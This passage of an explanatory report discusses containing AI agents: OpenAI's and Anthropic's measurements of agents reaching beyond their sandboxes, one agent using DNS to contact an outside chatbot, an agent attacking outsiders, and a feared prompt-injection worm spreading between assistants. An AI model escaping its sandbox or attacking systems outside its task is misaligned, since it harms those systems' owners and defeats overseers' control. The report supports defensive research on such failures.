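Companies can also try to make agents less likely to misuse their authority. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the set of problems involved in that incident. OpenAI measured a baseline rate with the short, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. It reports that the rate can fall to less than 1% of that baseline when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and scaffold, and that it also falls below 1% of the baseline for Codex, its coding agent.

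This is a large effect for an easy change, and it suggests that tests with a bare scaffold may overstate how often a finished product would misbehave. But OpenAI calls the experiments behind the Codex figure preliminary, and in both cases it says that the rate "can" drop this far, not that it typically does. OpenAI also designed the test after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the next failure may involve a situation that neither the test nor the prompt covers.

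A ratio also doesn't say how many attempts remain. Suppose half of all agents tried to compromise something under the old prompt, and one in 200 did under the new one. In a group of 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.005)^1200 ≈ 0.998
```

One successful agent may be enough if it can share what it finds, as in the Hugging Face incident. A proof that a connection doesn't exist covers all 1,200 agents.

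Anthropic found a smaller reduction in a similar test. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then behaved badly far less often than earlier models had. Anthropic tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions with auto mode, and giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Such measures cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. If a model started at a rate of one in three, a 96% reduction would still leave it reaching outside in more than one case in a hundred.

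The reporting tool may matter more than it seems. The early Opus 4.6 model attacked outsiders after it couldn't abort its task, and impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Agents stuck on such tasks need a permitted way to report the problem.

Instructions can also lose their effect during a long run. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A scaffold could repeat the reminder before every consequential action, but compliance would still depend on the model.

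### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

These incidents started an argument about whether better sandboxes would solve the problem. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who describes himself as an outsider to AI safety, tried to judge that argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

Many security specialists see the Hugging Face incident as a failure to take ordinary precautions. One of them, Thomas Ptacek, said in a comment quoted by Willison that even an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped and attacked most networks in this way. He thinks the incident surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure than they were.

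Others doubt that ordinary sandboxes can hold a capable agent. Dinaburg concluded from his escape experiment, mentioned earlier, that a standard virtual machine has too many places to attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees that such a machine won't contain an agent. A smaller or verified hypervisor might address this objection, which doesn't concern harm done through permitted actions.

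*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a third position, common among AI safety researchers. These researchers mostly see a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their operators intend. They expect agents to learn to reason covertly and to cause more damage as they improve. Covert reasoning would defeat a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it would not affect a theorem about connections.

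Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want companies to invest in control, by which they mean security for AI agents, and expect extra spending on it to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

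The record mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's account of past incidents. The agents at OpenAI and in Anthropic's four incidents used connections that a designer could have removed or restricted. In the AISI and Kiro cases, however, the agents' access was valid and at least partly needed for the work. A sandbox that preserved that access would have left the opportunity for harm, so the outcome depended on someone else's approval or the model's own judgement. As companies remove connections that agents don't need, cases like these should make up a larger share of the remaining harm. That is a reason to keep working on alignment even if one accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account. Anthropic similarly calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers and says that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

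Some useful connections are also hard to remove. Programs need DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, for much of what they do on a network, so designers often leave it open. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes how harm could spread between agents that are all correctly sandboxed. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package registry changed what the recipients did. Green imagines the same setup with email, Slack and shared documents in place of the registry, and people's personal assistants in place of the training runs. That would have everything needed for a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. He also points to evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating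 prompt injections, though he knew of none in the wild.

Stronger isolation between the assistants wouldn't stop such a worm, because it would travel in messages that people want their assistants to read and send. The worm would spread more slowly if assistants could only draft replies and needed their owners' approval to send them. But owners would then have to read every draft, which is much of the work the assistants were supposed to save.
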